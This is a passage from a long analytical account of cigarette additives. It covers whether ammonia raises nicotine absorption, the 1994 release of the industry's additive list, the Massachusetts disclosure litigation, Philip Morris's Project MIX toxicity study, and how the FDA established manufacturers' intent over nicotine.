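| No additives in the sheet or blend | 1.11 | 8.5 | 0.83 | 6.19 |

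Removing the ammonia compounds nearly halved the ammonia in the tobacco and cut the ammonia in the smoke by about a third. Nicotine and pH hardly changed, and the cigarette with no additives had the most nicotine in its smoke. Ellis and colleagues had found similar results in 1999, when they varied the ammonia in Marlboro Lights tobacco from 0.12 to 0.31 percent.

A rough count of molecules helps explain this. The added ammonia accounted for about 5.4 micrograms of the ammonia in the smoke, or one molecule for every 16 of nicotine. Even if each ammonia molecule had freed a nicotine molecule, only about 6 percent of the nicotine would have been converted to the free form. That would still be a big increase if 1 or 2 percent was free to begin with, so the count alone does not rule out an effect. But smoke also contains acids that compete for the ammonia. Chen lists 0.3 to 1.7 milligrams of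 acetic acid alone in the smoke of an unfiltered cigarette.

Very little of the ammonia in tobacco reaches the smoke. Chemists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bought 50 brands and reported their results in *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke*. Under standard machine smoking, the smoke contained 0.1 to 2.1 percent of the tobacco's ammonia. With bigger, more frequent puffs and blocked ventilation holes, it contained 1.8 to 5.3 percent. Philip Morris brands delivered the most on average under both conditions. Some of the remaining ammonia stays in the filter or drifts off the burning tip, and some has already reacted with sugars. Lauterbach and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the products of those reactions form acids when burned, which would cancel part of the ammonia's effect.

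Burning tobacco also produces ammonia. Inaba, Uchiyama and Kunugita (2018), in *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers of and sidestream smoke*, tested 35 brands sold in Japan. American Spirit, which was long advertised as additive-free, averaged 0.30 milligrams of ammonia per gram of tobacco, compared with 1.24 for Philip Morris brands. But when the researchers measured the smoke that drifts off the tip of four brands, American Spirit Light produced the most ammonia, 6.92 milligrams per cigarette. Marlboro Black Menthol produced 5.23, even though its tobacco had more than six times as much ammonia. A cigarette low in ammonia before lighting can therefore produce plenty of it when it burns. Smokers don't inhale most of this smoke, though, so the result is little evidence of how much nicotine they get.

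### Nicotine in smokers' blood

Three research groups avoided the trouble with smoke pH by measuring nicotine in smokers' blood, and Jeong-Im reviews all three trials. Armitage and colleagues (2004) made three cigarettes that differed only in their ammonia compounds. The control's smoke contained 16 micrograms of ammonia, compared with 26 for a version treated mainly with DAP and 38 for one treated with urea, which releases ammonia when heated. Total nicotine was about the same in all three.

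Ten regular smokers smoked each cigarette in three ways. They held the smoke in their mouths, inhaled it with 75 millilitres of air so that it stayed in the airways, and inhaled it with 500 millilitres, which is closer to normal smoking. Nicotine levels in blood from the smokers' veins did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the cigarettes. With only ten people, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

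Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2011) had 51 smokers try two commercial brands, Caballero Smooth and Gauloises Brunes, on separate days. Both brands had a declared nicotine yield of 0.7 milligrams and similar filter ventilation, but the Gauloises tobacco had 3.43 milligrams of ammonium salts per gram, nearly four times the 0.89 in the Caballero. Nicotine levels in the smokers' venous blood did not differ significantly between the brands.

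This trial was larger, and its brands differed widely in ammonia, but they presumably differed in other ways too, and one of those could have hidden an effect of ammonia. Inaba and colleagues object that the trial included no cigarette with very little ammonia. The Caballero had about three times as much as the American Spirit average, so if a small amount of ammonia produces the full effect, both brands in the trial might have had it.

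Blood from a vein is also a poor measure of how fast nicotine reaches the brain, which matters because drugs that reach the brain faster tend to be more addictive. Inhaled nicotine passes from the lungs into the arteries and reaches the brain within seconds, and a short early peak may have blurred by the time the blood returns through the veins. McKinney and colleagues (2012) therefore took arterial blood from 34 smokers for about a minute after a puff, sampling every second or two at first. One test cigarette contained no reconstituted tobacco. The other contained 20 percent reconstituted tobacco with DAP, and its smoke had nearly twice as much ammonia. Nicotine levels in the arteries did not differ significantly between the two cigarettes.

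McKinney's trial is the most direct test of whether ammonia speeds up nicotine absorption, and its result counts against the idea. But the participants inhaled through a custom-built device, which may not have matched how people really smoke. The DAP cigarette also yielded about 9 percent less nicotine on a smoking machine, so equal blood levels could conceivably hide a small gain from the ammonia. Manufacturers had submitted the paper to the FDA with their applications, which is a good reason to want an independent repeat but not to dismiss the result.

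The form of the nicotine may matter less once smoke reaches the lungs. Smoke particles land there on a thin layer of fluid that resists changes in pH. At pH 7.4, the pH of blood, the formula gives a free share of about 20 percent, whatever form the nicotine arrived in. As free nicotine crosses into the blood, protonated nicotine loses its protons and replaces it, much as it does when a chemist shakes a solution with chloroform. If this happens quickly enough, nearly all the nicotine enters the blood in either case.

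A 2023 study of male rats, *Pharmacokinetic differences in nicotine and nicotine salts mediate reinforcement-related behavior*, found that nicotine salts were more reinforcing than free-base nicotine. It used a single dose in the self-administration tests and did not involve cigarette smoke, so it is weak evidence about Marlboro. But it is a reason not to assume that free-base nicotine is always more addictive.

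### How far the evidence goes

Experiments that changed the ammonia in realistic cigarettes found almost no change in smoke pH or blood nicotine. Sound chemistry, the smokers' ratings and Gullotta's brain-wave results support the view that ammonia matters, but the experiments bear more directly on what ordinary smokers got. Jeong-Im found no conclusive evidence that ammonia at typical American levels substantially increases nicotine's availability to the body, although the FDA had long held that companies used ammonia to make cigarettes more addictive.

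Jeong-Im also noted that none of the studies included a positive control, which here would be a cigarette with enough ammonia to clearly change free nicotine. Without one, a trial can't show that its methods would have detected an effect. The pH values in the studies ranged only from 5.3 to 6.3, which the formula converts to a free share of 0.2 to 2 percent. This is a serious gap in the evidence on whether free-base nicotine reaches the brain faster. It matters less for the question about ammonia, because adding commercial amounts mostly failed to move the smoke out of that range.

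Many of the test cigarettes were also heavily ventilated, and the extra air may have masked an effect. Jeong-Im recommended raising the ammonia step by step until smokers noticed an off-flavour, to see whether nicotine absorption changed before then. Such a trial could settle much of the dispute, particularly if it measured nicotine in arterial blood and used an unventilated cigarette.

### What the companies believed

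The companies' internal documents are direct evidence only of what the companies thought ammonia did. A Reynolds chronology credited it with "stronger physiological impact with less harshness", and Brown & Williamson taught blenders in its handbook that ammonia freed nicotine. Neither statement shows what happened in a smoker's body. Gullotta's summary comes closer because it reports an experiment, but how much it shows about smokers depends on the data behind it.

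The later trials fit the companies' public denials better than they fit the handbook, but this doesn't make the denials candid. In 1995 Brown & Williamson denied that ammonia increased nicotine absorption, four years after its handbook had called ammonia an "impact booster". Perhaps by "impact" its staff meant only a sensation in the throat, in which case both statements could be true.

The FDA did not have to prove that ammonia worked. Kessler testified that the important point was whether companies had altered nicotine "with the intent of increasing its effectiveness", which a company could do even if the change failed. Even if blood tests one day showed that Brown & Williamson was wrong about its treated sheet, they could not establish what the company had hoped to gain when it bought a factory to make the sheet.

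## The additive list of 1994 and the tests outsiders could not repeat

Ammonia compounds were only a few of the roughly 600 substances that American companies added to cigarette tobacco. The public had no list of the rest until April 1994. The federal government had one, but a 1984 law required officials to keep it confidential and let the companies leave out which company used each substance and in which brands.

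Even after the list was public, outsiders could not easily find out what the additives did. To test their effects, a laboratory needs the same cigarette with and without the additive, and shops sold only the version with it. Philip Morris later made both versions for Project MIX, a study of 333 additives, and its own scientists interpreted the results.

### A list in a locked cabinet

The U.S. Congress's *Comprehensive Smoking Education Act* (1984) required everyone who made, packaged or imported cigarettes to give the health secretary a yearly list of the ingredients they added to tobacco. The act specified a list that "does not identify the company which uses the ingredients" or the brand that contains them. Companies could also file as a group through a representative, and the six largest makers pooled their ingredients in one list. They did not have to report amounts, or anything they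 added to the paper or filter.

Officials had to treat the list as a trade secret. Congress required a custodian to store it in a locked cabinet or file whenever no authorised person was using it, and to record everyone who looked at it. A congressional committee could ask for a copy, but the health department then had to notify whoever had filed the list.

The secretary could report to Congress on any ingredient that seemed to pose a health risk, but that risk is hard to judge without knowing the amount used. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard told Congress in 1994 that the makers had promptly supplied quantities, in confidence, when the department asked for them. According to the Frontline transcript, he added that the department had never told Lorillard of a problem with any ingredient. But the 1984 provision gave the department no power to approve or ban ingredients, so the lack of complaints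 did not amount to approval. Researchers outside the government could not see the names or the quantities.

### Who released the list, and when

The industry released the list on Wednesday 13 April 1994, the day before the seven tobacco executives testified. The Roanoke Times' *Cigarette Additives Disclosed* (1994) reported the next morning that R.J. Reynolds had distributed it. A Reuter dispatch in The Independent, *Tobacco firms publish cherished secrets*, gave the number of ingredients as 599. The Surgeon General's report of 2000 credits the release to attorneys for six manufacturers, which is consistent with Reynolds having handed out the copies.

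The ABC News programme *Day One* probably did not release the list on 7 March, although one widely copied account credits it with doing so. *Day One* did broadcast a report on cigarettes that night, but ACSH's *What Do the Recent Revelations Mean for Tobacco Control?*, by someone who had pitched the story to ABC, describes the report as a follow-up to an exposé on nicotine manipulation. Reporters also called the list long-secret in April, which is unlikely if a national programme had released it five weeks earlier.

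National Public Radio (NPR) reported part of the list first, naming 13 potentially toxic additives in April 1994. Peabody Awards' *Tobacco Stories* credits NPR's reports with prompting the industry to publish the rest, while The Roanoke Times attributed the release to pressure from Congress. Both probably played a part. On 26 May, Philip Morris USA ran an advertisement, *The Cigarette Ingredient Controversy* (1994), that complained of an "unauthorized release" of some ingredients and offered the full list to anyone who telephoned.

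That advertisement also rules out the August 1994 date given in *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011), a study based on company documents.

### What 599 names left out

The list did not show amounts, brands, or which additives companies used together. No cigarette came close to containing all 599 additives, and a Dutch study, *Website Use and Effects of Online Information About Tobacco Additives*, puts the average at 68. An American smoker had no way to tell which additives were in a particular pack.

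Some companies already told foreign customers more. France required packs to show the percentage of additives in the cigarette. The Surgeon General reported that this figure ranged from 6.2 to 10.0 percent on American-made Camel, Kent, Marlboro and Winston cigarettes sold there. Britain's list of permitted additives set a maximum level for each one.

An additive's name reveals little about why a company used it. Cocoa, for example, might be added for a chocolate flavour or to make harsh smoke easier to inhale. It also contains theobromine, a relative of caffeine that can widen the airways, so a company could conceivably want it for its effect on the lungs. Knowing the amount would help to narrow this down, since a trace of cocoa could add flavour but would hardly work as a drug. But the same amount could make smoke both tastier and smoother, so even the full recipe would not show which effect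 the company cared about.

The companies' main message was that the additives were safe. Reynolds said the FDA had approved 98 percent of them for use in food, which leaves about a dozen that it had not. Philip Morris cited an "independent safety assessment" by six scientists, who had concluded that the ingredients were "not hazardous under conditions of use". Wertz and colleagues found that a law firm representing Philip Morris had commissioned the scientists' report in March 1994. That doesn't make the report wrong, but Philip Morris overstated how independent it was.

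Approval for use in food is also poor evidence that an additive is safe to smoke, because a cigarette heats its ingredients to high temperatures and the smoker inhales what they turn into. Licorice extract contains glycyrrhizin, which produces carcinogens when burned. Ron Davis, Michigan's chief medical officer, pointed out that the Surgeon General's 1984 report noted evidence that cocoa made tar more carcinogenic. Philip Morris had recognised the problem by 1963, when its head of research, Helmut Wakeham, wrote that strictly speaking only published studies could establish a list of safe substances "for things which are inhaled", and that there were relatively few such studies.

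Rabinoff, Caskey and colleagues (2007), in *Pharmacological and chemical effects of cigarette additives*, later investigated what the listed substances could do. They reviewed more than 10,000 documents, according to HealthDay's *Tobacco Additives May Be Harmful to Public Health*, and concluded that more than 100 of the 599 had relevant pharmacological actions. Some could help maintain nicotine delivery or make cigarettes more addictive. Others could mask the smell of smoke or the symptoms of illnesses that smoking causes.

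The review is useful as a list of possibilities but is much weaker evidence of what the additives did in cigarettes, since a substance can have a well-known action at one dose and none at a hundredth of it. A list of 599 substances with so many plant extracts would probably include dozens of mild drugs even if nobody had chosen them for their drug effects. The list was also 13 years old by then, and it was unclear how many of the additives companies still used. Rabinoff and colleagues wrote that whether companies specifically intended these uses "is unknown".

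### Brand lists in Massachusetts

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law to get some of the information missing from the federal list. Companies had to list each brand's added ingredients in descending order of amount, apart from tobacco, water, reconstituted tobacco sheet and anything recognised as safe when burned and inhaled. The state health department could publish the lists if it had a "reasonable scientific basis" for thinking this could reduce health risks. According to *Takings, trade secrets, and tobacco*, the state attorney general also had to advise that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking of property.

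Philip Morris fought the law partly through other businesses. *Hiding in the Shadows* (Velicer and Glantz, 2015) traced the campaign through internal documents. In October 1996 the company hired a consultancy, Chayet Communications Group. The next month the consultancy's president, Neil Chayet, wrote to executives at Kraft Foods, then a Philip Morris subsidiary, warning that "food police" could use the same approach against caffeine or fat. In December Chayet had lunch with 15 representatives of local businesses and trade associations, many from the petrol or convenience store trade, and later sent them a sheet of "facts" to use against the rules.

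The tobacco companies stayed away from the state's hearing in January 1997, which Philip Morris expected to be a "media circus". The trade groups sent written comments instead. Richard Salinsky, the president of the petrol company Best Petroleum, argued that ingredient lists could make some brands look healthier than others. The worry was reasonable, because many smokers had misunderstood tar figures. The New England Convenience Store Association warned that cigarette makers would withdraw their brands from the state and put shops out of business. The association had earlier received $12,500 for promoting a Tobacco Institute programme.

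Philip Morris also commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults that March. About three-quarters supported disclosing ingredients, but only about a third supported disclosing brand formulas. The pollsters tested arguments against disclosure too. The claim that the federal government "already reviews every tobacco product ingredient for safety" persuaded more than half of the respondents. The claim was misleading, since companies could add an ingredient without the government's approval.

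The campaign's effect is unclear. Judges decided the dispute in Massachusetts. The documents include a draft court brief for the Grocery Manufacturers Association, but the association never filed it. Philip Morris planned a similar campaign in Vermont, with postcards on restaurant counters and warnings about the recipes for ice cream and pancake syrup, but the bill there died in committee, apparently before the company had carried out the full plan.

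### The trade-secret argument in court

The companies first argued that federal law prevented Massachusetts from making its own rules. They lost that argument on appeal in August 1997, according to the summary in Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris v. Harshbarger* (1997). Their second argument relied on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret is a kind of property that loses its value once everyone knows it, and the companies said that brand lists would let competitors copy their products.

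A federal district court agreed with the companies, but a panel of appeal judges sided with the state. The panel reasoned that there was no less burdensome way to tell consumers whether their brand contained harmful additives, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. *Court Rejects State Law Compelling Ingredient Disclosure* (Wolf and Barzilay, 2003) reports that the appeal court then reheard the case and reversed the panel. The court ruled on 2 December 2002 that the law was an unconstitutional taking.

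The court accepted that protecting public health might be a compelling aim. But it held that the law was not tailored closely enough to that aim, and that speculative health gains did not justify the loss of valuable secrets, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002). The state had also offered the companies no substantial benefit in exchange. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) notes, however, that the three judges split three ways, and that they blocked disclosure instead of ordering the state to pay for it.

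The claim that competitors would copy the recipes was only partly convincing, since the big companies already analysed each other's cigarettes. But this analysis was slow, and a list of additives in order of amount would have saved rivals time. Small companies without the laboratories to do the analysis themselves would have gained the most.

The court reasonably called the health gains speculative, but they were speculative partly because of the secrecy. Researchers needed to know which brands contained a certain additive before they could find out whether smokers of those brands got sicker or found it harder to quit.

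In 1997, Minnesota required companies to disclose whether each brand contained detectable levels of ammonia, arsenic, cadmium, formaldehyde or lead, either in the unburnt cigarette or in its smoke. The industry sued, but agreed to drop the case in its 1998 settlement with the state. Outside laboratories could measure all five substances in a bought pack, so companies had little basis for calling their presence a trade secret.

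### What companies report today

The 1984 system remained in use four decades later. The CDC, the federal public health agency, told companies to file their ingredient lists by 31 March 2024, with a registry number for each chemical. The lists still didn't have to link an ingredient to a company or brand. The agency kept them in a locked safe in a locked office and did not accept them by email. It also refused laboratory results in place of a list, because it knew of no analysis that would identify everything a company had added.

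The FDA gets more information because the 2009 law that gave it authority over tobacco requires companies to report ingredients by brand and quantity, including those in papers and filters. Companies must also submit ingredient information when they apply to sell a new product or claim that it is substantially equivalent to an old one. But as Velicer and Glantz note, the public cannot see the ingredient information in these applications because it counts as a trade secret.

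The Netherlands requires companies to report the amount and function of each additive, and since 2012 a government institute has published information about additives online. The stated function doesn't prove why a company used an additive, because a company that adds cocoa can report its function as "flavour" whatever its actual purpose.

### A cigarette that nobody could buy

Outside laboratories had no untreated Marlboro to use in studying ammonia, and they had the same problem with every other additive. Washing the additives out of a bought cigarette would not have worked, because water also removes nicotine and natural sugars. Spraying an additive onto plain tobacco might have shown what that substance can do, but without company figures a laboratory would have had to guess the dose and what else to include.

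A manufacturer can test the effect of additives by making cigarettes without them. Philip Morris had plenty of experience with such tests. One internal document lists 170 projects between 1973 and 1995, many on single additives.

Project MIX, which began in August 1997, was larger. Wertz and colleagues link its origins to Philip Morris's preparations for FDA regulation. The company made seven test cigarettes. The control contained only tobacco, and the other six contained three overlapping groups of additives, each at a low and a high level. The first group had 177 additives and the second had 277. The third was mostly menthol, with cocoa shells, licorice extract and corn syrup. The company replaced some of the tobacco with additives to keep the weight the same.

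The low level was meant to resemble commercial cigarettes. The high level was only 1.5 or 3 times as much, and for menthol it was no higher. The researchers said the cigarettes would not have burned normally with more additives. That may be true of a mixture of hundreds of additives, but a single additive could be added at a much higher level. In an earlier study the company had added citric acid at 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the tobacco, hundreds of times the amount in the first group.

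Philip Morris's laboratory in Germany, INBIFO, measured 51 substances in the smoke. It also tested whether the smoke damaged cells or caused mutations, and exposed rats to it for 90 days. The results appeared in January 2002 as four papers in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. The papers concluded that the 333 additives "did not add to the toxicity of smoke", even at the high levels.

### How a rise can look like a fall

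Wertz and colleagues disputed this conclusion, although they thought the laboratory work was probably sound. They objected mainly to how Philip Morris presented the smoke measurements. The company divided the amount of each toxin by the smoke's total particulate matter (TPM), which is everything the filter pad catches, including water and nicotine. The cigarettes with additives produced 13 to 28 percent more TPM than the control.

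Suppose additives raise a cigarette's total particulate matter (TPM) by 20 percent and its level of one toxin by 10 percent, while nicotine falls slightly because the cigarette contains less tobacco.

| | Control | With additives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM per cigarette | 10 mg | 12 mg | +20% |
| Toxin per cigarette | 100 µg | 110 µg | +10% |
| Nicotine per cigarette | 1.00 mg | 0.95 mg | −5% |
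| Toxin per mg of TPM | 10.0 µg | 9.2 µg | −8% |
| Toxin per mg of nicotine | 100 µg | 116 µg | +16% |

Someone who smokes the whole cigarette as the machine does gets 10 percent more of the toxin. But the toxin appears to have fallen by 8 percent when its amount is divided by total particulate matter (TPM). Any toxin that rises by a smaller percentage than TPM will seem to fall.

The choice made a large difference in Project MIX too. Wertz and colleagues counted changes of about 20 percent or more, measured in three ways:

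| Basis of comparison | Rises | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Per mg of TPM | 7 | 24 |
| Per cigarette | 18 | 12 |
| Per mg of nicotine | 23 | 9 |

These counts include some substances more than once because they rose in more than one group of additives. Cadmium, lead and hydrogen cyanide were among those that rose per cigarette, but 12 of the changes per cigarette were falls.

Philip Morris published the figures per cigarette in a table in the paper, and Wertz and colleagues used them for their own analysis. But the paper's graphs and discussion relied on the figures per milligram of TPM, and the graphs left out 19 of the 51 substances. INBIFO had also measured ammonia in the smoke, and the paper omitted those results.

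Internal documents show when the method of reporting results changed. The original plan, from January 1998, called for results per cigarette. The following month, INBIFO's Wolf Reininghaus told Philip Morris that the test cigarettes produced 10 percent more total particulate matter (TPM) and 20 percent more acrolein, an irritant. He said the rise in acrolein was "no relevant difference" after compensating for TPM, though dividing 1.20 by 1.10 still gives a rise of about 9 percent. In October, at Philip Morris's request, INBIFO changed the plan to report and analyse results relative to TPM.

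### Philip Morris's reply

Philip Morris's researchers had already defended dividing the toxins by total particulate matter (TPM) when Vleeming and colleagues criticised it in a letter to the journal. Vleeming's group wanted to divide by the weight of tobacco in each cigarette, which would have made the increases look even larger. The company's researchers said they used TPM because it matched the animal and cell studies and because smokers choose cigarettes by tar and taste.

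The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because the company changed its plan for analyzing the smoke only after seeing early results. The second is about which brand people choose, but how they smoke it matters more. Smokers tend to puff harder when a cigarette gives them little nicotine, so toxin per milligram of nicotine is probably the best of these measures, and it is the one on which the additives look worst.

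Dividing by total particulate matter (TPM) shows whether each milligram became more toxic. Philip Morris's results suggest that for most of the toxins it did not. But a smoker who gets more particulate matter from each cigarette can still be worse off, and the company's conclusion was about the toxicity of cigarettes as well as smoke.

### The rats

The design of the animal study had the same problem. INBIFO diluted the smoke so that every group of rats breathed the same concentration of TPM. Smoke from the cigarette with 28 percent more TPM therefore needed more dilution, and those rats got about 22 percent less of each cigarette's smoke than they would have at the control's dilution. This was a fair way to compare equal amounts of particulate matter, but it removed one of the main effects of the additives, the increase in TPM, before the rats breathed the smoke.

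The groups were also small, usually nine rats each. The published paper reported 26 statistically significant changes, which the researchers dismissed as showing no clear pattern. Wertz and colleagues recalculated the results as if each group had contained 50 rats with the same averages and spread. They got 194 significant changes, which they took as a sign that a larger study would have found many more effects.

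The recalculation is much less persuasive than their analysis of the smoke. With nine rats per group, averages differ a good deal by chance. A larger study would normally shrink those chance differences, but Wertz and colleagues kept them the same size and treated them as if they came from groups of 50. In a simple comparison of two groups with no real difference between them, this would produce a "significant" result about 40 percent of the time, instead of the usual 5 percent. They used a stricter test that corrects for multiple comparisons, so their false-positive rate would have been lower, but many of the 194 changes could still be noise. The small groups are a good reason to doubt Philip Morris's reassurance, but they are not evidence of harm.

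Wertz and colleagues also went too far in suggesting that regulators could use the data to eliminate all 333 additives. A rise in lead from a cigarette with 177 additives does not show which of them caused it, and some may have had no effect. Philip Morris also overreached in 2001 when it cited the unpublished results in papers defending individual additives, including cocoa and menthol, because tests of a large mixture could have missed one harmful additive.

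British American Tobacco published a similar study of 482 additives in the same journal in 2004, with ten rats per group and much the same conclusion. Because the rats had no choice about inhaling the smoke, neither company's study could show whether additives lead more people to start smoking or fewer to quit, which may be their most harmful effect.

The documents also describe how Philip Morris got its papers published. Edward Carmines, who led Project MIX, told colleagues that it was "an inside job. We went to a journal whose editor knew us." The editor, Joseph Borzelleca, had served on the company's scientific advisory board. This connection is a reason to doubt that the reviewers examined the papers rigorously, but it does not affect the measurements.

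Even with the internal files, Wertz and colleagues could not find out why Philip Morris chose these 333 additives, or why it used so few rats. They urged regulators to demand the raw data and every draft of the study plan, because a reader of the final papers could not have known that the company had changed the plan after seeing early results.

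## How the FDA established what the makers intended

The FDA's authority over nicotine depended on the makers' purpose, whereas nobody had to prove why Philip Morris put cocoa in its cigarettes. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats a product other than food as a drug if it is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". By 1994 few scientists outside the industry doubted that nicotine affected the body, so the legal argument was mostly about the word "intended".

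Congress added that phrase in 1938, largely to cover slimming remedies, according to FDA (1995). The 1906 law had covered only products intended for disease, and obesity did not count as a disease. Courts later applied the phrase to a wrinkle smoother, liquids for growing hair and an oxygen device for tired athletes.

A cigarette could be a drug if its seller meant it to work as one. In a case decided in 1959, the FDA claimed authority over Trim Reducing-Aid Cigarettes because they were sold as a way to lose weight. Makers of ordinary brands promised no such effect.

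### Why the FDA declined in the late 1970s

In the late 1970s Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), an anti-smoking group, petitioned the FDA to regulate all cigarettes as drugs or devices. The agency agreed with ASH that evidence other than advertising could show intent, but found the group's evidence too weak. ASH had studies showing that nicotine had some effects on animals and people, and some early research on addiction. It had no evidence that the companies knew about these effects or adjusted nicotine to produce them, and nobody had yet worked out what share of smokers were addicted. In 1980 an appeals court deferred to the FDA's decision but left the agency free to change its mind.

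Joseph Califano, health secretary under President Jimmy Carter, told Congress in 1994 that he would have "moved to regulate" if he had known what was in the companies' files. He said Carter and the Surgeon General, Julius Richmond, agreed. But he said this fifteen years later, when he no longer had to make the decision. When Kessler's staff first discussed regulating tobacco in the early 1990s, some called it a fool's errand or political suicide, and Califano would presumably have met the same fears.

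But the FDA's brief in the ASH case gives Califano some support. One of the two grounds the agency gave at the time for refusing was that it had no evidence "of any other sort", apart from companies' claims, that the makers intended cigarettes to affect the body.

### Three ways to prove intent

In its 1996 determination, the FDA set out three ways to prove intent and argued that any one of them was enough:

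- **Foreseeable effects.** A company intends an effect if a reasonable manufacturer would foresee that the product will have it and that a substantial proportion of customers will use the product to get it. The American Psychiatric Association recognised tobacco dependence in 1980, and by 1994 every major health organisation with expertise in addiction had concluded that nicotine was addictive.
- **Actual use.** A company's intent can be inferred if customers use the product predominantly as a drug. The FDA cited studies that put the share of smokers who were addicted at 77 to 92 percent.
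- **The makers' own statements, research and actions.** The FDA took the ordinary meaning of "intend" from a dictionary, as having a use in mind or designing something for it, and looked for evidence of both.

The first two required nothing from company files, but they prove something weaker than design intent. A coffee company can foresee that many customers will drink its coffee to wake up, even if the people choosing the beans think only about flavour. The cigarette companies made roughly the same claim about nicotine, and only evidence of what they had thought and done could show whether it was true.

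### What the patents could prove

Kessler recalled in his testimony for the Department of Justice that patents were the FDA's "first window" into how companies handled nicotine. In March 1994 he showed Congress charts listing 33 of these patents, including nine for new chemical variants of nicotine.

In one example from the patents, inventors used a chlorofluorocarbon solvent to make a nicotine concentrate, which they used to raise a blend from 2.3 to 5.2 percent nicotine. In another, they used pressurized carbon dioxide to move nicotine from burley into flue-cured tobacco, which ended up with 4.83 percent. Another patent was for a cigarette that would deliver more nicotine in the first few puffs than in the last few.

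This was good evidence that companies knew how to set nicotine levels but, as Kessler conceded, not that they used these methods.

Patents give a little more evidence of purpose, because inventors usually explain what problem they are solving. One inventor wrote of keeping nicotine high enough for "the desired physiological activity, taste, and odor". That phrase lists the drug effect alongside taste and smell, so either side could have quoted it. Inventors also have a reason to list every benefit they can think of.

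The patents on nicotine-like molecules were harder to explain by taste. In one, the inventors reported that their chemicals tranquillised animals, which they tested partly by seeing whether rats could hang from a rotating rod. Kessler did not understand why a cigarette company would want such molecules until two former Philip Morris scientists explained it.

### DeNoble, Mele and the rats

Victor DeNoble, a behavioural psychologist, and Paul Mele worked at Philip Morris in the early 1980s. They told the FDA that the company wanted a molecule that would act on the brain as nicotine does without harming the heart. To judge the candidates, they needed to know how strongly each one reinforced behaviour compared with nicotine.

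They used a standard test called self-administration, which measures whether rats will keep pressing a lever to inject themselves with a drug. The National Institute on Drug Abuse used the same test to judge whether people were likely to abuse a substance.

The rats pressed the lever for nicotine and developed tolerance, so a given dose had less effect over time. But the researchers saw no withdrawal, and nicotine was a fairly weak reinforcer under their conditions. In November 1983 Shep Pollack, the president of Philip Morris, visited the laboratory and watched the rats inject themselves. DeNoble told him that the result predicted a potential for abuse but did not by itself prove that nicotine was addictive.

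DeNoble and Mele submitted their work to a scientific journal and then withdrew it. They said Philip Morris had made them withdraw it and had stopped them from presenting the results at a meeting of the American Psychological Association. The FDA checked the first claim with the journal's editor, Herbert Barry, whose information confirmed that the company was behind the withdrawal. The FDA later obtained the manuscripts.

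The science did not stay secret for long after Philip Morris withdrew the work. Other researchers reported in 1981 that monkeys would work for nicotine, and in 1984 that rats would. But Philip Morris's own discovery, and the fact that its president had gone to look, stayed hidden for another decade.

The search for a nicotine substitute is better evidence of what Philip Morris intended than the rats' behaviour is. The company was trying to remove one of nicotine's drug effects and keep another, and it chose among candidates by their effects on the brain and behaviour. If it had valued nicotine mainly for taste, this would have been a strange way to replace it. But the programme concerned possible future products and ended in 1984, so it is only indirect evidence of why Marlboro contained as much nicotine as it did.

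DeNoble also said that in the early 1980s he had some doubts about whether nicotine was addictive in humans, because the data did not yet exist. An executive could have honestly shared those doubts in 1983, but that was much harder by April 1994, when seven executives denied under oath that nicotine was addictive.

### What former employees could add

William Farone, who had supervised 150 people as Philip Morris's director of applied research, told the FDA that most industry scientists and product developers were convinced that nicotine was the main reason people smoked. He also explained how designers used blends and filters to reach a chosen ratio of nicotine to tar.

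A former employee can describe what colleagues took for granted and never wrote down, which chemists cannot learn by analyzing a cigarette. But memories fade, and former employees may hold grudges. Farone had left Philip Morris in 1984. Kessler thought him reliable because he was precise and company documents supported his account. Kessler had weaker support for Ian Uydess, the other Philip Morris scientist who gave a statement. He could say only that Uydess's account was consistent with what the FDA had learned elsewhere.

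The informants probably helped most by telling investigators where to look, as Wigand had with Y-1. They took a risk by talking. Kessler knew some of them only by code names, and recalled that DeNoble, Mele, Farone, Uydess and Wigand were all afraid of the industry.

### The companies' own papers

The FDA started with a few internal company documents, mostly from lawsuits in the 1980s. Kessler's first testimony to Congress included a 1972 memo by William Dunn of Philip Morris, who asked readers to think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine". But Kessler said the same day that the agency could not yet establish intent.

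The first large collection surfaced in May 1994. Merrill Williams, a paralegal in Louisville, had taken Brown & Williamson papers from a law firm that was sorting them. In one paper from the 1960s, a senior official wrote that "we are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Kessler recalled that when he read such statements, he knew the evidence had become much stronger. Another collection, on Philip Morris's behavioural research, came from an archive that a doctors' group maintained in Houston. Some papers had already been available to any determined visitor, such as those of John Hill, the industry's public relations adviser, which the FDA's historian got from the Wisconsin Historical Society.

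Many of the most quotable documents are about why people smoke. In 1969 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's vice president for research, told the company's board that the ultimate explanation for smoking was the "pharmacological effect of smoke upon the body of the smoker". He added that smokers would put cigarettes before food when food was scarce. This is excellent evidence of what the directors had heard, but it does not show that anyone then chose a blend to supply the effect.

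Plans and experiments come closer to showing what the makers intended. In 1979 Philip Morris had at least 16 studies of nicotine under way, including six on rats and five on the human brain. Dunn's plan for that year justified the programme on the grounds that it would help the company develop "new and improved smoking products". The company's researchers also treated nicotine as a drug rather than a flavouring when they began studying whether hyperactive children might take up smoking as teenagers, since stimulants calm such children and nicotine is a stimulant.

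Quotations alone could mislead, because anyone searching three decades of memos by a big company's many scientists will find some damning sentences. The companies disputed many of the quotations, and the FDA's replies about Philip Morris alone take up some thirty pages. Wakeham's talk to the board and Pollack's visit to the laboratory partly address this problem, because they show that the research reached the top of the company. The FDA's case is also stronger where a company's knowledge, research and products all support the same conclusion. Merit probably comes closest to this. Philip Morris believed smokers wanted nicotine for its drug effect, studied how much of it to keep as tar fell, and sold a very light cigarette with unusually rich tobacco.

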